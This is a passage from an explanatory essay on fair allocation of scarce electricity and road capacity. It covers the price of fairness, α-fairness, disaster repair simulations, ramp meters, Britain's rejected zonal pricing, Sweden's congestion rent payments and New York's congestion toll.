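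### Decisions that take minutes or seconds

Nobody can hold a vote every time a dispatch program runs, but a public body can adopt a standing rule and review the results later. Switzerland has such a rule for electricity shortages. According to Primeo Energie's *Informationen für Privatkunden*, the authorities first appeal to people to save power. By ordinance, they can then ban non-essential uses such as illuminated advertising, ration customers who use more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and finally cut off individual areas for several hours at a time. Swissinfo reports that rationing covers 34,000 large users, who consume half the country's electricity, and that the plan tries to spare hospitals from the outages.

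A public body can also compare the consequences of several rules before it votes. *Welfare implications of power rationing* simulates a national shortage in Germany and calculates which counties would lose power under four criteria: random selection, the lowest total cost, the lowest cost to the most affected region, and the fewest people affected.

Even if the body chooses carefully, engineers still have to fill in details when they turn its decision into a formula, and those details can affect who bears the burden. For this reason, *The power of assumptions* (de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the normative assumptions behind published algorithms for managing grid congestion.

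A standing rule can also seem fair and still work badly. Route Fifty's *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer* (2024) reports that vulnerable communities often wait longer under the usual order for restoring power after a storm. This may be because they are farther from the critical infrastructure that utilities reconnect first, or because they have older lines that need more repairs. The rule itself doesn't show any of this, so the later review has to examine who actually waited.

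Reviews and appeals are slow compared with the decisions they cover. Norway set up a price scheme for household electricity by law in June 2025, and in August a complaint alleged that the scheme broke state aid rules. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy was still answering the complainants ten months later, according to its *Norway Price for electricity* (2026). A program that makes a decision every five minutes would make more than 80,000 in that time.

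Appeals may nevertheless do more for acceptance than explanations. Hosseini and colleagues cite an experiment with an online tool for dividing goods, in which people considered an allocation fairer if they could change it. Explaining the procedure and the outcome did not have this effect. If that applies to power cuts, publishing the reasons for a rule won't be enough to win acceptance unless people also have a real chance to change it.

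### Lobbying the regulator or the designer

Organized or wealthy districts can capture a public body, so that it serves them instead of the public. During the debate over British price zones, Murray's *'Zonal pricing': Rival lobbying campaigns move up a gear* reported that a study claiming £55 billion in savings came out in the same week as a new campaign against the plan. Both sides could afford to campaign, but Riverside probably couldn't.

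Leaving the decision to operators and designers doesn't remove this risk. Some of the Dutch interviewees suspected that the most vocal or best-connected parties got the pilot projects, and others complained that companies requested large amounts of capacity just to secure a place in the queue. Grid operators, not an elected council, made those decisions. Interviewees also worried that closed software from private suppliers would make it hard for the operators to influence or justify design choices.

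A regulator is probably the more obvious target for lobbying, because everybody knows it makes the decision. But a district that lobbies a regulator in an open hearing leaves a record that its rivals can answer, while a utility can ask its supplier to change a weight without anyone in Riverside finding out. This favors the public body if it works in the open and poorer districts can afford to take part. A regulator that approves whatever the utility proposes offers no such protection, and its approval makes the designer's choice harder to challenge.

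## How much total service a fairer rule costs

Whoever ends up choosing the rule, a regulator or an engineer, will want to know how much a fairer one gives up. The usual measure is the price of fairness, which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced in *The Price of Fairness* (2011):

price of fairness = (greatest possible total − total under the fairer rule) ÷ greatest possible total

The line to Hillside and Riverside can deliver at most 106.7 MWh in total. The table shows the loss under each allocation from the earlier examples, first in megawatt-hours and then in welfare, again assuming that each neighborhood's welfare rises with the square root of its electricity.

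| Rule | Hillside and Riverside (MWh) | Total (MWh) | Price in MWh | Price in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 80 and 26.7 | 106.7 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Floor of 32 MWh | 72 and 32 | 104 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Nash's rule | 60 and 40 | 100 | 6.25% | 0.5% |
| Equal shares | 48 and 48 | 96 | 10% | 2% |
| Linear weight above 1.5 on Riverside | 0 and 80 | 80 | 25% | 37% |

An operator can give up a lot of total service without making the distribution much fairer. When it weights Riverside heavily, it delivers a quarter less electricity in total, and Hillside gets none.

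How much a fairer rule reduces the total also depends on whether the operator adds up energy or welfare. Equal shares reduce the megawatt-hours delivered by 10% but welfare by only 2%, because Riverside's welfare gain makes up for most of Hillside's loss. Two engineers can therefore correctly report very different reductions for the same allocation.

### One setting from total benefit to maximin

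An operator can move between most of these rules by changing a single number, α. The method, α-fairness, entered network engineering through Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, who wanted computers to share crowded data links fairly. If *u* is the amount each location receives, the operator maximizes

the sum of u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or the sum of log u when α = 1

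This is the total-benefit rule when α is 0 and Nash's rule when α is 1, and it approaches maximin as α grows without limit.

An extra megawatt-hour adds u^(−α) to the score. If Riverside has half as much electricity as Hillside, an extra megawatt-hour in Riverside counts twice as much as one in Hillside when α = 1, four times as much when α = 2 and 32 times when α = 5.

Since each megawatt-hour for Riverside takes 1.5 times as much capacity as one for Hillside, the operator moves capacity to Riverside until an extra megawatt-hour there counts 1.5 times as much. At α = 2, this happens when Hillside gets 53.9 MWh and Riverside 44.0, a ratio of √1.5, or about 1.22. Total service is then 8.1% below the maximum. Setting α to 0.5 gives the earlier square-root rule. Below about 0.37, Hillside still gets all 80 MWh it asked for, so a regulator that set α to 0.3 would not change either location's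 supply.

### How high the price can go

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, worked out a ceiling on the price for every value of α. They assume that each party could get the same amount if it had the network to itself, as Hillside and Riverside could, and that the operator can choose any mixture of two feasible allocations. For *n* parties, the ceilings for the two best-known rules are:

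Nash's rule: 1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n

Maximin: 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)²

| Number of parties | Nash's rule (α = 1) | α = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 47% | 56% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 90% | 96% |

With two neighborhoods, equal shares can never reduce total service by more than 11.1%, so the 10% loss in the example is close to the worst case. With a hundred neighborhoods, the loss could be almost total. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the ceiling on losses under maximin is exact for any number of parties, and the ceiling under Nash's rule is exact when the number is a perfect square.

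Such large losses occur when some parties need scarce capacity in many places at once. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a data network with this property, but a road can have it too. Suppose a road has five bottlenecks, each able to carry 1,000 cars an hour. Five groups of drivers each cross a different bottleneck, four other groups cross all five, and every group would like to send 1,000 cars an hour. An operator that maximizes the number of trips admits only the short-distance drivers, for 5,000 trips an hour. Under maximin, each of the nine groups gets 200 trips an hour, for a total of 1,800. This is a 64% loss from the maximum, which equals the ceiling for nine parties.

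But a long trip presumably does more for the driver than a short one. If the operator counted bottlenecks crossed instead of trips, as a rough measure of distance, both allocations would score 5,000, so the fairer one would not reduce total service.

The ceiling on the loss rises further when the most each party could get alone is unequal. In the earlier example where each megawatt-hour for Riverside took 11 units of the line, Riverside could get at most 10.9 MWh even with the line to itself. The total-benefit rule would deliver 83.6 MWh in total and maximin only 20, a loss of 76%, even though there are still only two neighborhoods.

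Favoring efficiency can also reduce service to the worst-served party, a loss that Bertsimas and colleagues measure relative to maximin. In the worst case with n parties, the share of its maximin service that this party keeps shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n under Nash's rule, but only to 1/√n at α = 2. A large network therefore needs a higher α than a small one to give its worst-served location similar protection, but raising α also increases the possible loss of total service.

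They suggest that a manager can use these worst cases to choose α once, as a long-term policy, and apply it to every decision. Their case study concerns airlines competing for landing slots, and they doubt the airlines would accept a balance that changed with each day's data. Neighborhoods on a power line might also object to this. But a policy designed for the worst case may sacrifice fairness on a network where a fairer rule would have reduced total service very little.

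### Restoring power after a disaster

Mao and colleagues measured how much total service is lost under fairer repair plans, using a standard test network with 32 points of demand. In their scenario, a disaster breaks six lines and splits the network into seven areas, and ten repair workers have 24 hours to reconnect them. The baseline plan minimizes total cost, at $73 for each MWh supplied and $2,000 for each MWh that customers go without. The fairer plans maximize an α-fair score calculated from the share of its demand that each point receives over the day.

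The table shows the results, with the service at the worst-served point converted into hours of full supply.

| Plan | Energy given up | Increase in total cost | Worst-served point (hours out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Fair, with a limit on cost | 1.0% | 9% | 10 |
| α = 1 | 6.0% | 54% | 9 |
| α = 2 | 9.7% | 88% | 14 |
| α = 5 | 8.3% | 75% | 14 |
| Maximin | 5.8% | 52% | 14 |

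Under the lowest-cost plan, an area with little demand and no generators of its own has no power for 17 hours, because the crews first reconnect places where they can restore more load. Maximin moves the area's repair forward and shortens the blackout to 10 hours. In return, a larger area with its own generator, solar panels and batteries has deeper power cuts between about 5 and 11 in the evening.

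Maximin serves 5.8% less energy than the lowest-cost plan but costs 52% more. The two figures are consistent because the lowest-cost plan already serves nearly everyone. Its cost and the prices imply that about 4.8 of 74 MWh go unserved, compared with about 8.8 under maximin. A utility can therefore make the sacrifice for fairness look small or large by choosing which percentage to quote.

Maximin, the strongest fairness setting, oddly loses less total service than α = 2 or α = 5. Mao and colleagues explain that their fairness score uses the percentage of demand served at each point, whatever its size, whereas the loss is measured in megawatt-hours. Raising a small point from 50% to 60% improves the score as much as raising a large one, but it takes far less energy. When they gave every point the same demand, the loss never fell as α rose, and it leveled off at 14.2%. Maximin also depends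 only on the worst-served point, so among the plans that served that point equally well, they could choose the one that delivered the most energy.

The most useful result for a utility may be the plan that limits total lost service. Mao and colleagues tried limits of 25%, 40% and 50% above the minimum loss. At α = 1, 2 and 10, all three limits gave the same outcome, in which the worst-served point gained three hours in exchange for 1% of the energy. Raising it by another four hours, to the maximin level, meant giving up almost 5% more. The loss jumps because a crew either repairs a line early or doesn't, so there may be no plan in between.

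In *Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration to Promote Fairness in Proactive Load Shedding*, Zhou, Zamzam and Bernstein (2026) limit how often and how deeply an operator can cut power to the same block of customers over several rounds of deliberate cuts. Later cuts then fall on blocks that the operator would otherwise have spared. They tested the method on a small network based on a standard one with 13 connection points and on a larger simulated one. Their abstract reports fairer decisions but gives no figure for the extra load lost. In the single emergency that Fang, Wang and Ding simulated, the extra loss was only about 0.2% of the available supply.

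### Traffic signals and freeway ramps

Two recent traffic simulations appear to show that a fairer rule can increase total service. Riehl and colleagues made two separate changes to the standard signal controller in their model of five junctions in Esslingen. The first gives the busiest approach less extra green time if drivers on the other approach have already waited long. With the second, a driver who has just missed a green light and faces a long wait can get the next one early, and the approach that lost the time gets it back in the following cycle.

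Over 20 runs, the first version let through an average of 2.8% more vehicles and cut the average delay from 127 to 114 seconds. The second didn't significantly change efficiency, but delays were slightly more equal.

A true price of fairness can't be negative, because no rule can exceed the greatest possible total. The result means the original controller was some way from the best achievable one. The first version also accounts for waiting times, which the original ignores, so part of the gain may come from better information rather than fairness.

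It is harder to say which drivers were worse off. In one set of figures, the first version shortened the median delay by 17 seconds for drivers who started on the main road and by 9 seconds for those from side roads, so the gap between them grew. A separate breakdown of average delays shows both groups waiting slightly longer under the first version than under the original controller, which is incompatible with a drop in the overall average. In that breakdown, main-road drivers waited 169 seconds and side-road drivers 167 under the second version, compared with 135 and 141 under the original controller. Riehl and colleagues conclude that the second version shifts the disadvantage to the main road, but these figures show both groups waiting longer. Until somebody reconciles the two sets of figures, the safest finding is that neither version reduced the number of vehicles that got through.

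The other simulation concerns ramp meters, traffic lights that limit how many cars enter a freeway. A widely used controller called ALINEA adjusts each ramp separately, based on how crowded the freeway is just beyond it. This can leave drivers at some ramps waiting much longer than others. In *C-EQ-ALINEA*, Riehl, Badissi and colleagues (2026) added a term that pulls each ramp's inflow toward the average inflow of neighboring ramps, with nearer ramps counting for more. They ran it ten times on a model of Amsterdam's 32-kilometer ring road and measured results during the congested hours, 10 a.m. to 6 p.m.

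Total delay was 3,591 hours without ramp meters, 2,230 with ALINEA and 1,479 with the best version of the new controller. At the worst ramp, the average delay fell from 330 seconds under ALINEA to 259 under the new controller. Of the eleven ramps compared, only the one with the shortest delays got worse, from 48 seconds to 67.

But about 4,000 fewer cars set off than under ALINEA, a drop of 9%. Riehl and colleagues consider this throughput robust, though the drop could also be service lost to the fairer rule. If the missing drivers were still waiting to get in, an average wait of just over 11 minutes each would cancel the whole improvement over ALINEA. The model also leaves out the limited space on the ramps, where long queues could spill back onto city streets and delay people who never use the freeway.

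### What small networks can show about a city

Few studies report how much a fairer rule reduces total service. De Carvalho and colleagues found in their review of local power networks that researchers seldom make the trade-off between fairness and efficiency explicit and often invent their own fairness measures, which makes results hard to compare. According to the review, the grid operator usually bears the loss, through higher running costs or less renewable power on its network. Customers at the stronger points of the network also lose out when the operator reduces their solar output so that those at the end of the line can produce more.

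The simulations that do report how much total service is lost are good evidence against the claim that fairness always requires a large loss, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about the loss in any particular city. The possible loss grows with the number of competing locations, and a city has thousands. The actual loss may not be large, since the worst cases need a particular layout, but a small loss on 32 points or five junctions doesn't rule out a large one in a city.

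The models also leave out things that could change the result. Mao and colleagues assume that the utility knows all the damage from the start and that the outside grid can supply whatever the repaired lines can carry. They simplify the physics of the network, so some of their plans might not work on a real one. Riehl and colleagues fix the traffic demand in advance, but real drivers might switch to a side street once its lights improved and lengthen the queue there.

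A utility or a traffic department could get a better estimate from its own records. It already has a model of its network and data on past shortages, so it could simulate last summer's evenings under two rules and compare the total service. The simulation would include the real layout and differences in demand, but it couldn't predict how people would respond to a new rule.

### Fairness that keeps people taking part

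Fairness could even be profitable because of how people respond to it, according to *Fairness as an Investment* (Chen and Xu, 2026). The paper studies virtual power plants, companies that control many household batteries, car chargers and thermostats and sell their combined flexibility to the grid. Participation is voluntary, and households earn money when the company calls on them. A company that maximizes today's profit keeps calling on the cheapest households, and the others may lose interest.

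In the model, the energy a household makes available depends on how much the company has used it recently, with diminishing returns. If *x* is recent use on a scale from 0 to 1, availability is

1 − e^(−6x)

Suppose the company can spread a total use of 0.6 over two households. If one household provides all of it, that household's availability is 0.97 and the other's is zero. If they share it equally, each has an availability of 0.83, for a total of 1.67. Under equal sharing, the company makes less money today because it calls on a more expensive household, but it has more energy to sell when prices spike.

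Chen and Xu simulated 257 households over 225 events, using behavior estimated from a Norwegian experiment. Moderate limits on the difference between the most-used and least-used households raised long-run profit. Stricter limits reduced the gain, and the strictest could turn it into a loss, partly because the company had to sell less energy when expensive households couldn't make up the shortfall. Relaxing the limit whenever it would reduce total sales avoided that loss and kept the distribution almost as equal.

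The result depends heavily on the link between past use and future availability. When Chen and Xu weakened the link, the advantage shrank, and at the weakest settings strong fairness lost money. In the Norwegian data, households that had responded more in the recent past also cut their consumption more when offered a payment. Being called on may have kept them engaged, but some households may always have been keener than others, in which case spreading the calls would achieve much less. Chen and Xu also multiplied wholesale prices by about 40, because actual prices were far below what the households wanted for taking part.

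The argument applies less directly to Hillside and Riverside. A household in a virtual power plant can leave, but Riverside's residents can't switch to another line, so treating them badly doesn't reduce the supply available to everyone else. They can still put political pressure on the operator. Riehl and colleagues report that politicians have intervened against ramp meters in several places because people thought the meters were unfair, even though they saved time overall. In the Amsterdam simulation, switching off ALINEA would increase total delay by 61%. If a fairer controller made such a shutdown much less likely, it could be worth a loss of several percent in total service. However, Riehl and colleagues didn't ask any drivers whether the new controller seemed fairer.

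## Whether losing locations are compensated: electricity price zones and road charges

The total-benefit rule is easier to defend if the winners actually compensate the losers, as Hillside could afford to do for Riverside. Two recent disputes show whether this happens in practice, one over splitting Britain's electricity market into price zones and the other over New York's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan.

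### How Britain pays for full lines

Great Britain has a single wholesale price for electricity. Companies trade as if any power plant could reach any customer, although much of the wind power is in Scotland and most of the demand is in the south. When the lines in between cannot carry all the power that was traded, the system operator pays wind farms in the north to produce less and gas plants in the south to produce more, a process called redispatch.

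Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, puts the cost of balancing the grid at £2.7 billion in 2024/25, including £1.9 billion caused by full power lines. It warns that without reform the cost could reach £4 billion to £8 billion a year by 2030. At its peak, the cost would add £60 to £140 a year to a household's bills, and lower-income households would bear a disproportionate share.

The single price therefore already comes with a compensation scheme, but it compensates wind farms, not neighborhoods. *Risk and reward of transitioning from a national to a zonal electricity* (Franken, Lyden and Friedrich, 2025) explains that when the operator reduces a wind farm's output, the wind farm earns as much as if it had kept running. Consumers all over the country pay for that.

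With price zones, traders could only trade as much power across the main bottlenecks as the lines there can carry. Power would be cheap where wind farms produce more than local demand and expensive where gas plants have to run. Nobody would pay a wind farm for electricity that the lines between zones couldn't carry. When those lines are full, the operator would collect the price difference between the zones as congestion rent.

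The British government began considering locational prices in 2022. According to UKERC, a research center, some energy suppliers, some government bodies and the regulator supported price zones, arguing that they would encourage companies to generate power where it is cheapest and ease grid congestion. Generators, owners of transmission lines, investors and some industry groups replied that zones would make investment riskier, so companies would demand higher prices in the next auctions for renewable power.

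### What six zones would have done from 2022 to 2024

Franken and colleagues simulated every half hour from 2022 to 2024 twice, once with a single price and once with six zones. For each day, they adjusted the line capacities in their open-source model until it needed as much redispatch as the real grid had. Octopus Energy, which campaigned for zones, helped fund the study.

In 69% of hours there was too little wind to fill the lines, so the zones made almost no difference. In nearly all the others, wind farms set a very low price in the north while gas plants set a high one in the south. Over the three years, consumers would have paid about £113 billion instead of £120 billion, saving £9.4 per MWh, or more than £2.3 billion a year. Only £3.1 of the £9.4 comes from running the system more efficiently, and the other £6.3 is congestion rent, which is counted entirely as a gain to consumers.

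Most of the saving would have come out of northern generators' earnings. Wind farms and nuclear plants there would have lost around 30%, and hydroelectric plants, whose operators have some choice about when to run them, about 20%. Most plants in the south would have gained a little. Batteries and other storage would have earned about 10% more wherever they were, because zonal prices fluctuate more and storage owners profit from buying low and selling high.

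Society as a whole would have gained between £376 million and £766 million a year, mainly because gas plants would have run less. Over the three years, that gain totals about £1.8 billion, while consumers would have saved £7 billion, so roughly three-quarters of their saving would have been a transfer from others.

### Who paid for the forecasts, and why they differ

Participants in the debate used forecasts of future benefits to support their positions. FTI Consulting's *Updated Assessment of the Impact of Locational Pricing in Great Britain* (2026), which Octopus Energy paid for, estimates that zones would bring gains of £54.8 billion to consumers between 2030 and 2050, or about £40 a year per household, and £24.2 billion to society. It estimates larger gains from separate prices at each node of the grid, at £72.7 billion for consumers and £30.7 billion for society. FTI Consulting published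 these figures in July 2026, a year after the government had rejected zones.

LCP Delta's *Zonal Pricing in Great Britain* (2025) is much less favorable. SSE, an energy company with large wind farms in Scotland, commissioned it. SSE would be among the companies that lose most under nodal prices, with a loss of £2.5 billion by FTI Consulting's estimate.

AFRY defends a third set of estimates in *Reflections on the locational pricing debate in Great Britain*. LCP Delta lists industry as the funder of AFRY's work, but Franken and colleagues cite a February 2025 report that AFRY prepared for the government's energy department.

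| Study | Funder | Period | Gain to society | Gain to consumers if they receive all the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franken and colleagues | Octopus Energy and public research funds | 2022–24 | £1.8 billion | £7 billion |
| FTI Consulting | Octopus Energy | 2030–50 | £24.2 billion | £54.8 billion |
| LCP Delta | SSE | 2030–50 | Between a £0.2 billion loss and a £10.9 billion gain | £19–26 billion |
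| AFRY | Industry, according to LCP Delta | 2030–50 | £25.0 billion, less after adjustments | Assumed equal to society's gain |

Part of the disagreement is only about what to count. FTI Consulting's previous estimate, from 2025, was £54.9 billion for consumers, which AFRY splits into a £25.2 billion gain to society and a £29.7 billion transfer to consumers. Using the same official energy scenario, AFRY estimated the gain to society at £25.0 billion. The two consultancies therefore agreed almost exactly on the size of that gain, but FTI could claim a saving of £29 a year on a typical bill and AFRY only £13.

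The remaining differences come from assumptions about the future. AFRY (2025) argues that the gain shrinks once the model lets investors and grid planners adapt to the new prices. LCP Delta lowered its earlier estimate of £5 billion to £15 billion to between zero and £11 billion after adding newer plans for transmission lines, since a bigger grid has fewer full lines. It also finds that the gain disappears if the operator can freely reverse the flow on cables to neighboring countries. FTI Consulting treats those cables as a large, lasting problem, because cheap Scottish wind lowers the single price and leads traders to sell power to France that the British grid can't deliver.

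The results for 2022 to 2024 don't reliably predict the 2030s either. Exceptionally high gas prices widened the price gap between north and south for part of that period, as did an older subsidy that made it worthwhile for many wind farms to sell at negative prices. Franken and colleagues nevertheless expect the annual gain to society to reach £1 billion to £2 billion after 2030, because there will be more wind power, storage and cables. They extrapolated that range from past years and did not run a new simulation of the future grid.

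### Three different conflicts

The public argument was mostly about how regions would fare relative to one another. LCP Delta simulated 12 zones for 2035 and compared each zone's wholesale price with a single national price.

| Area | Share of demand | Change in wholesale price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Scotland | 2.3% | £8 lower |
| Central Scotland | 5.7% | £3 higher |
| Most of England and Wales | 80.6% | £6 higher |
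| South Coast | 11.4% | £10 higher |

Zonal pricing would raise the wholesale price for nearly 98% of demand, even though it makes the market more efficient. This is because the single price leaves out the gas plants that the operator has to call on when the lines are full, which consumers pay for separately. In a zone that needs such a plant, its cost would set the price for everyone. Wholesale costs in 2035 would rise by £3.6 billion, but the cost of managing full lines would fall by £3.2 billion. Looking only at wholesale prices would therefore greatly overstate what southern households would lose. Even on the South Coast, a household that uses 2.7 MWh a year would pay only £27 more a year before the offsetting savings.

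Regional prices, like area scores for vulnerability, don't reflect who lives in each house. The University of Strathclyde's *Zonal pricing plans risked exacerbating fuel inequity* warns that regional prices could favor higher-income families in some places and hurt lower-income families in others.

The conflict between **consumers and generators** involves more money. In FTI Consulting's simulation of nodal prices, generators lose £42 billion, and ten developers bear almost half of that loss. Supporters of zones can argue that these companies have been earning more than their electricity is worth where they produce it. The companies can answer that they built under the rules of the time and couldn't have foreseen the change.

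Finally, zones could lower consumers' bills but make investment riskier. Britain planned to buy a lot of new wind power at auction while it was debating zones. Winners receive a contract for difference, which guarantees a fixed "strike price" for their electricity. Consumers top up the market price when it is lower and get money back when it is higher. A bidder that fears full transmission lines will stop its wind farm from selling electricity will ask for a higher strike price. UKERC estimated that uncertainty about zones could raise strike prices by up to £20 per MWh and cost consumers up to £3 billion a year until 2030. That is more than zones would have saved consumers each year from 2022 to 2024, and consumers would start paying it before any zones existed.

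Small changes in investors' expectations matter because the industry needs so much capital. According to LCP Delta, zones stop being worthwhile if they raise the cost of capital by 0.6 percentage points, and a one-point increase would cause a loss of £8 billion to £19 billion. Franken and colleagues don't dispute that the cost of capital might rise, but they argue that the gains are large enough to absorb an increase well above one point. Nobody can observe the increase in advance, and AFRY reasonably argues that it depends at least as much on what investors believe as on economic theory.

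### Several claims on the same rent

All the compensation proposals relied mainly on congestion rent, which was too small to meet all the claims on it. Suppose instead that the example has one power plant at the substation, which used to sell all 106.7 MWh at a single price of $750 and earned $80,000. The operator then introduces the locational prices of $667 and $1,000 but delivers the same amounts. Riverside pays $6,700 more and Hillside $6,700 less. Because generation costs nothing in the example, the plant's local price falls to zero and the operator collects the $80,000 as congestion rent. Compensating the plant in full would leave the operator nothing for Riverside.

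Consumers as a group also gain from price zones only if they receive the congestion rent. FTI Consulting estimates that from 2030 to 2050 zones would save consumers £51.4 billion in payments for managing full lines, but add £52.4 billion to wholesale costs and £10.8 billion to payments under contracts for difference. Without the £66.5 billion in congestion rent, consumers would be almost £12 billion worse off.

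On those figures, the rent could cover the losses of both consumers and generators and leave about £24 billion. LCP Delta's figures don't leave that margin, because consumers and producers would together lose between £26 billion and £30 billion before receiving any of the £29.5 billion rent. In 2035 alone, they would lose about £2 billion, and the rent would be £1.8 billion. LCP Delta still finds a small gain to society that year, but only because it includes the value of lower carbon emissions, which the operator can't use to compensate anyone.

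A central objection in Frontier Economics' *Impacts of zonal pricing on consumers and system flexibility* (2025), another report for SSE, was that consumers' gains depended on transfers from producers that might never happen. Octopus Energy's *How would a zonal pricing system actually work?* presents the congestion rent as a saving that the grid operator would simply pass on to customers. Each description is accurate only if the money is divided in a particular way.

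Franken and colleagues worked out what three schemes would have done for northern renewable generators.

| Scheme | Generators' earnings compared with the single price | Saving for consumers per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Honor existing contracts for difference, topping up from the zonal price | About 30% lower on average | £9.4 |
| Also use the rent to raise the price of each MWh delivered to the national average | About the same for half of them, around 20% lower for many others | £3.1 |
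| Use the rent to pay for what each would have sold under the single price | About 3% lower for all | £3.1 |

The second scheme protects a wind farm from low prices but not from failing to sell its power. The third spreads the loss from unsold power evenly, which restores about 97% of earnings and still leaves consumers a third of their saving. In principle, then, Britain could have compensated almost every existing renewable generator in the north and still lowered costs for consumers as a group.

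The missing 3% comes from power that the lines couldn't have carried. The operator still pays for this power under the single price, but a zonal market never buys it and so collects no rent on it. On March 21, 2024, when congestion was severe, the third scheme would have restored only 85%. Franken and colleagues also admit that the second and third schemes would be hard to introduce without distorting companies' bids. For example, a wind farm that gets extra money for each MWh it delivers has a reason to offer its power at almost any price.

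These results omit southern households. If northern generators receive all the rent, none is left to offset higher wholesale prices on the South Coast. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, in effect promised such an offset, according to LCP Delta. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Zonal energy pricing will not go ahead if it raises bills* reports his pledge not to take a decision that would raise prices in some parts of the country. The government could have kept that promise and also protected generators, but the rent alone might not have paid for both.

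French consumers might also have had a claim to compensation. FTI Consulting estimates that the undeliverable exports to France cost British consumers £18.7 billion and save French consumers £40.4 billion by lowering French prices. AFRY notes that Britain's trade agreement with the EU might oblige it to compensate its neighbors for ending such transfers. Paying that compensation would further reduce the benefit of zones.

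### The decision to keep one price

On July 10, 2025, the government chose to keep the single price. The energy department's *Review of electricity market arrangements (REMA)* (DESNZ, 2025) cites certainty for investors, fairness for consumers and lower costs. It argues that uncertainty about future prices and zone boundaries would have raised the cost of investment. Generators would continue to pay network charges that depend on their location, but consumers would share those costs nationally.

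*Locational Signals under Reformed National Pricing (RNP)* (Daly, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) identifies risk to investors as the main reason the government rejected price zones. Fear of a "post-code lottery", in which people's bills depend on their address, also contributed. Timing mattered because the department wanted bidders in the next auction to know the rules. AFRY had predicted that if the government rejected zones, it would be because nobody had developed a convincing way to manage investors' risk.

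According to the Energy Institute, Octopus Energy complained that the government had published no cost-benefit analysis of its alternative to zones. The department had promised a full analysis later in the year. The two sides also disagreed on how long zones would take to introduce. The government estimated at least seven years, according to CMS's *REMA Summer Update*, while FTI Consulting thinks a determined government could do it in two or three.

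Under the alternative, the government will publish a map of where new power plants and storage should go, and use network charges, grid connections and auctions to steer companies there. In *Reformed National Pricing (RNP)* (2026), published in April, DESNZ expects the cost of full power lines to peak at around £7 billion in 2030 and hopes new measures will save up to £1 billion of that. The map was due at the end of 2026, but Octopus Energy says it won't appear until at least 2027.

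The April plan promises not to change contracts for difference that companies already hold. The department is also preparing transitional protection in case it changes network charges significantly. Existing generators will therefore have the kind of protection they wanted under zones.

Other policies are producing some of the effects of zones. Octopus Energy points out that the government has confirmed discounts for households near wind farms. The government has also confirmed cheaper power for data centers in designated areas, a discount that FTI Consulting puts at £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the northeast of England. People in the north can therefore get cheaper electricity without a higher regional price in the south. Participants in the workshop that Daly and colleagues organized warned that the new planning tools may face some of the same regional and political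 objections as zones did.

### Sweden's payments to its expensive zones

Countries that already have price zones face fewer competing claims. Italy long paid generators the price in their own zone while charging consumers a national average, so bills in expensive zones didn't reflect the difference. Sweden lets consumer prices differ between zones, and in 2023 it used congestion rent to compensate the people who had paid most.

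Gas shortages had driven up electricity prices in southern Sweden, and the state-owned grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, had collected far more congestion rent than usual. It compensated households in the two southern zones based on the electricity they had used between October 2021 and September 2022. They received 50 öre per kilowatt-hour in the zone that includes Stockholm and 79 öre in the southernmost zone, around Malmö. A household near Malmö that had used 20,000 kilowatt-hours received 15,800 kronor. Households in the two northern zones received nothing in that round, but a later round covered the whole country.

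The payments depended on past consumption, so nobody could earn more by using extra electricity after the announcement. But the households that had used the most electricity received the most money, and the payments arrived months after the high bills. Sweden could pay consumers partly because it had created its zones in 2011, so northern generators weren't asking for compensation for a new rule.

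### New York's charge and the Bronx

New York's toll also raises money by charging for scarce space. Since January 5, 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, and less at night. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs both the subway and the toll, expected to raise about $500 million in the first year. State law had already assigned the money to public transportation, where it supports $15 billion of investment.

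Transit riders therefore benefit, as do drivers who value a faster trip at more than $9. Drivers who pay more than the time is worth to them lose, as do people who give up the trip, and those who live along the detours may lose too. The South Bronx caused the most concern because it already had heavy truck traffic and high asthma rates. The MTA's environmental review found that one version of the toll could add about 700 trucks a day to a stretch of the Cross Bronx Expressway.

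The agencies behind the toll promised $155 million over five years to limit such harm. About $100 million was for neighborhoods that already had heavy traffic and pollution. That included $20 million for an asthma program in the Bronx, $15 million for cleaner refrigerated trucks at the Hunts Point food market and $10 million for air filters in schools near highways. The rest was for regional measures, including the cheaper toll at night. The total is $31 million a year, or about 6% of the expected revenue. Trucks can change their route on the first day, but an asthma program takes years to have an effect. None of the money goes directly to households beside the expressway.

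Drivers on low incomes can also register to pay half price after their first ten trips in a month, and drivers who use the tolled tunnels get a credit. The largest concession went to all drivers. Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the planned $15 toll in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and brought it back at $9.

Traffic in the zone fell roughly as planned. The MTA counted about 11% fewer vehicles entering in 2025 than it expected without the toll. The Regional Plan Association, a research group that supports the charge, found that in the first half of the year drivers lost about a quarter less time to congestion inside the zone and about a tenth less in the Bronx. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that in the first six months fine-particle pollution fell by 22% in the zone and by less in the rest of the city.

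This is good evidence against a general shift of traffic into the Bronx, but weaker evidence about the blocks beside the expressway, because a borough can have less congestion overall while one road carries more trucks. We also can't tell from the benefits there whether the mitigation worked, since most of the improvement came from people driving less.

One of the lawsuits centered on compensation. New Jersey, whose residents pay the toll but don't control the revenue, argued that federal officials had neglected the effects on its communities. At the end of 2024, a federal judge let the toll begin but ordered the officials to explain better how they had decided on mitigation for different places. In February 2025, the US Department of Transportation tried to withdraw its approval of the program. The MTA sued, and in May another judge barred the department from punishing New York for continuing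 the toll, which remained in force through the end of that year.

### Shortcuts through residential streets

Navigation apps can shift traffic onto quiet streets without anyone collecting a toll. An app that sends drivers around a jam saves each of them a few minutes, but people on the side street get the noise and the risk. Even if the drivers gain more in total than the residents lose, no fund exists to pay the residents. The drivers are strangers who may never come back, and the company that suggested the route doesn't charge them for it.
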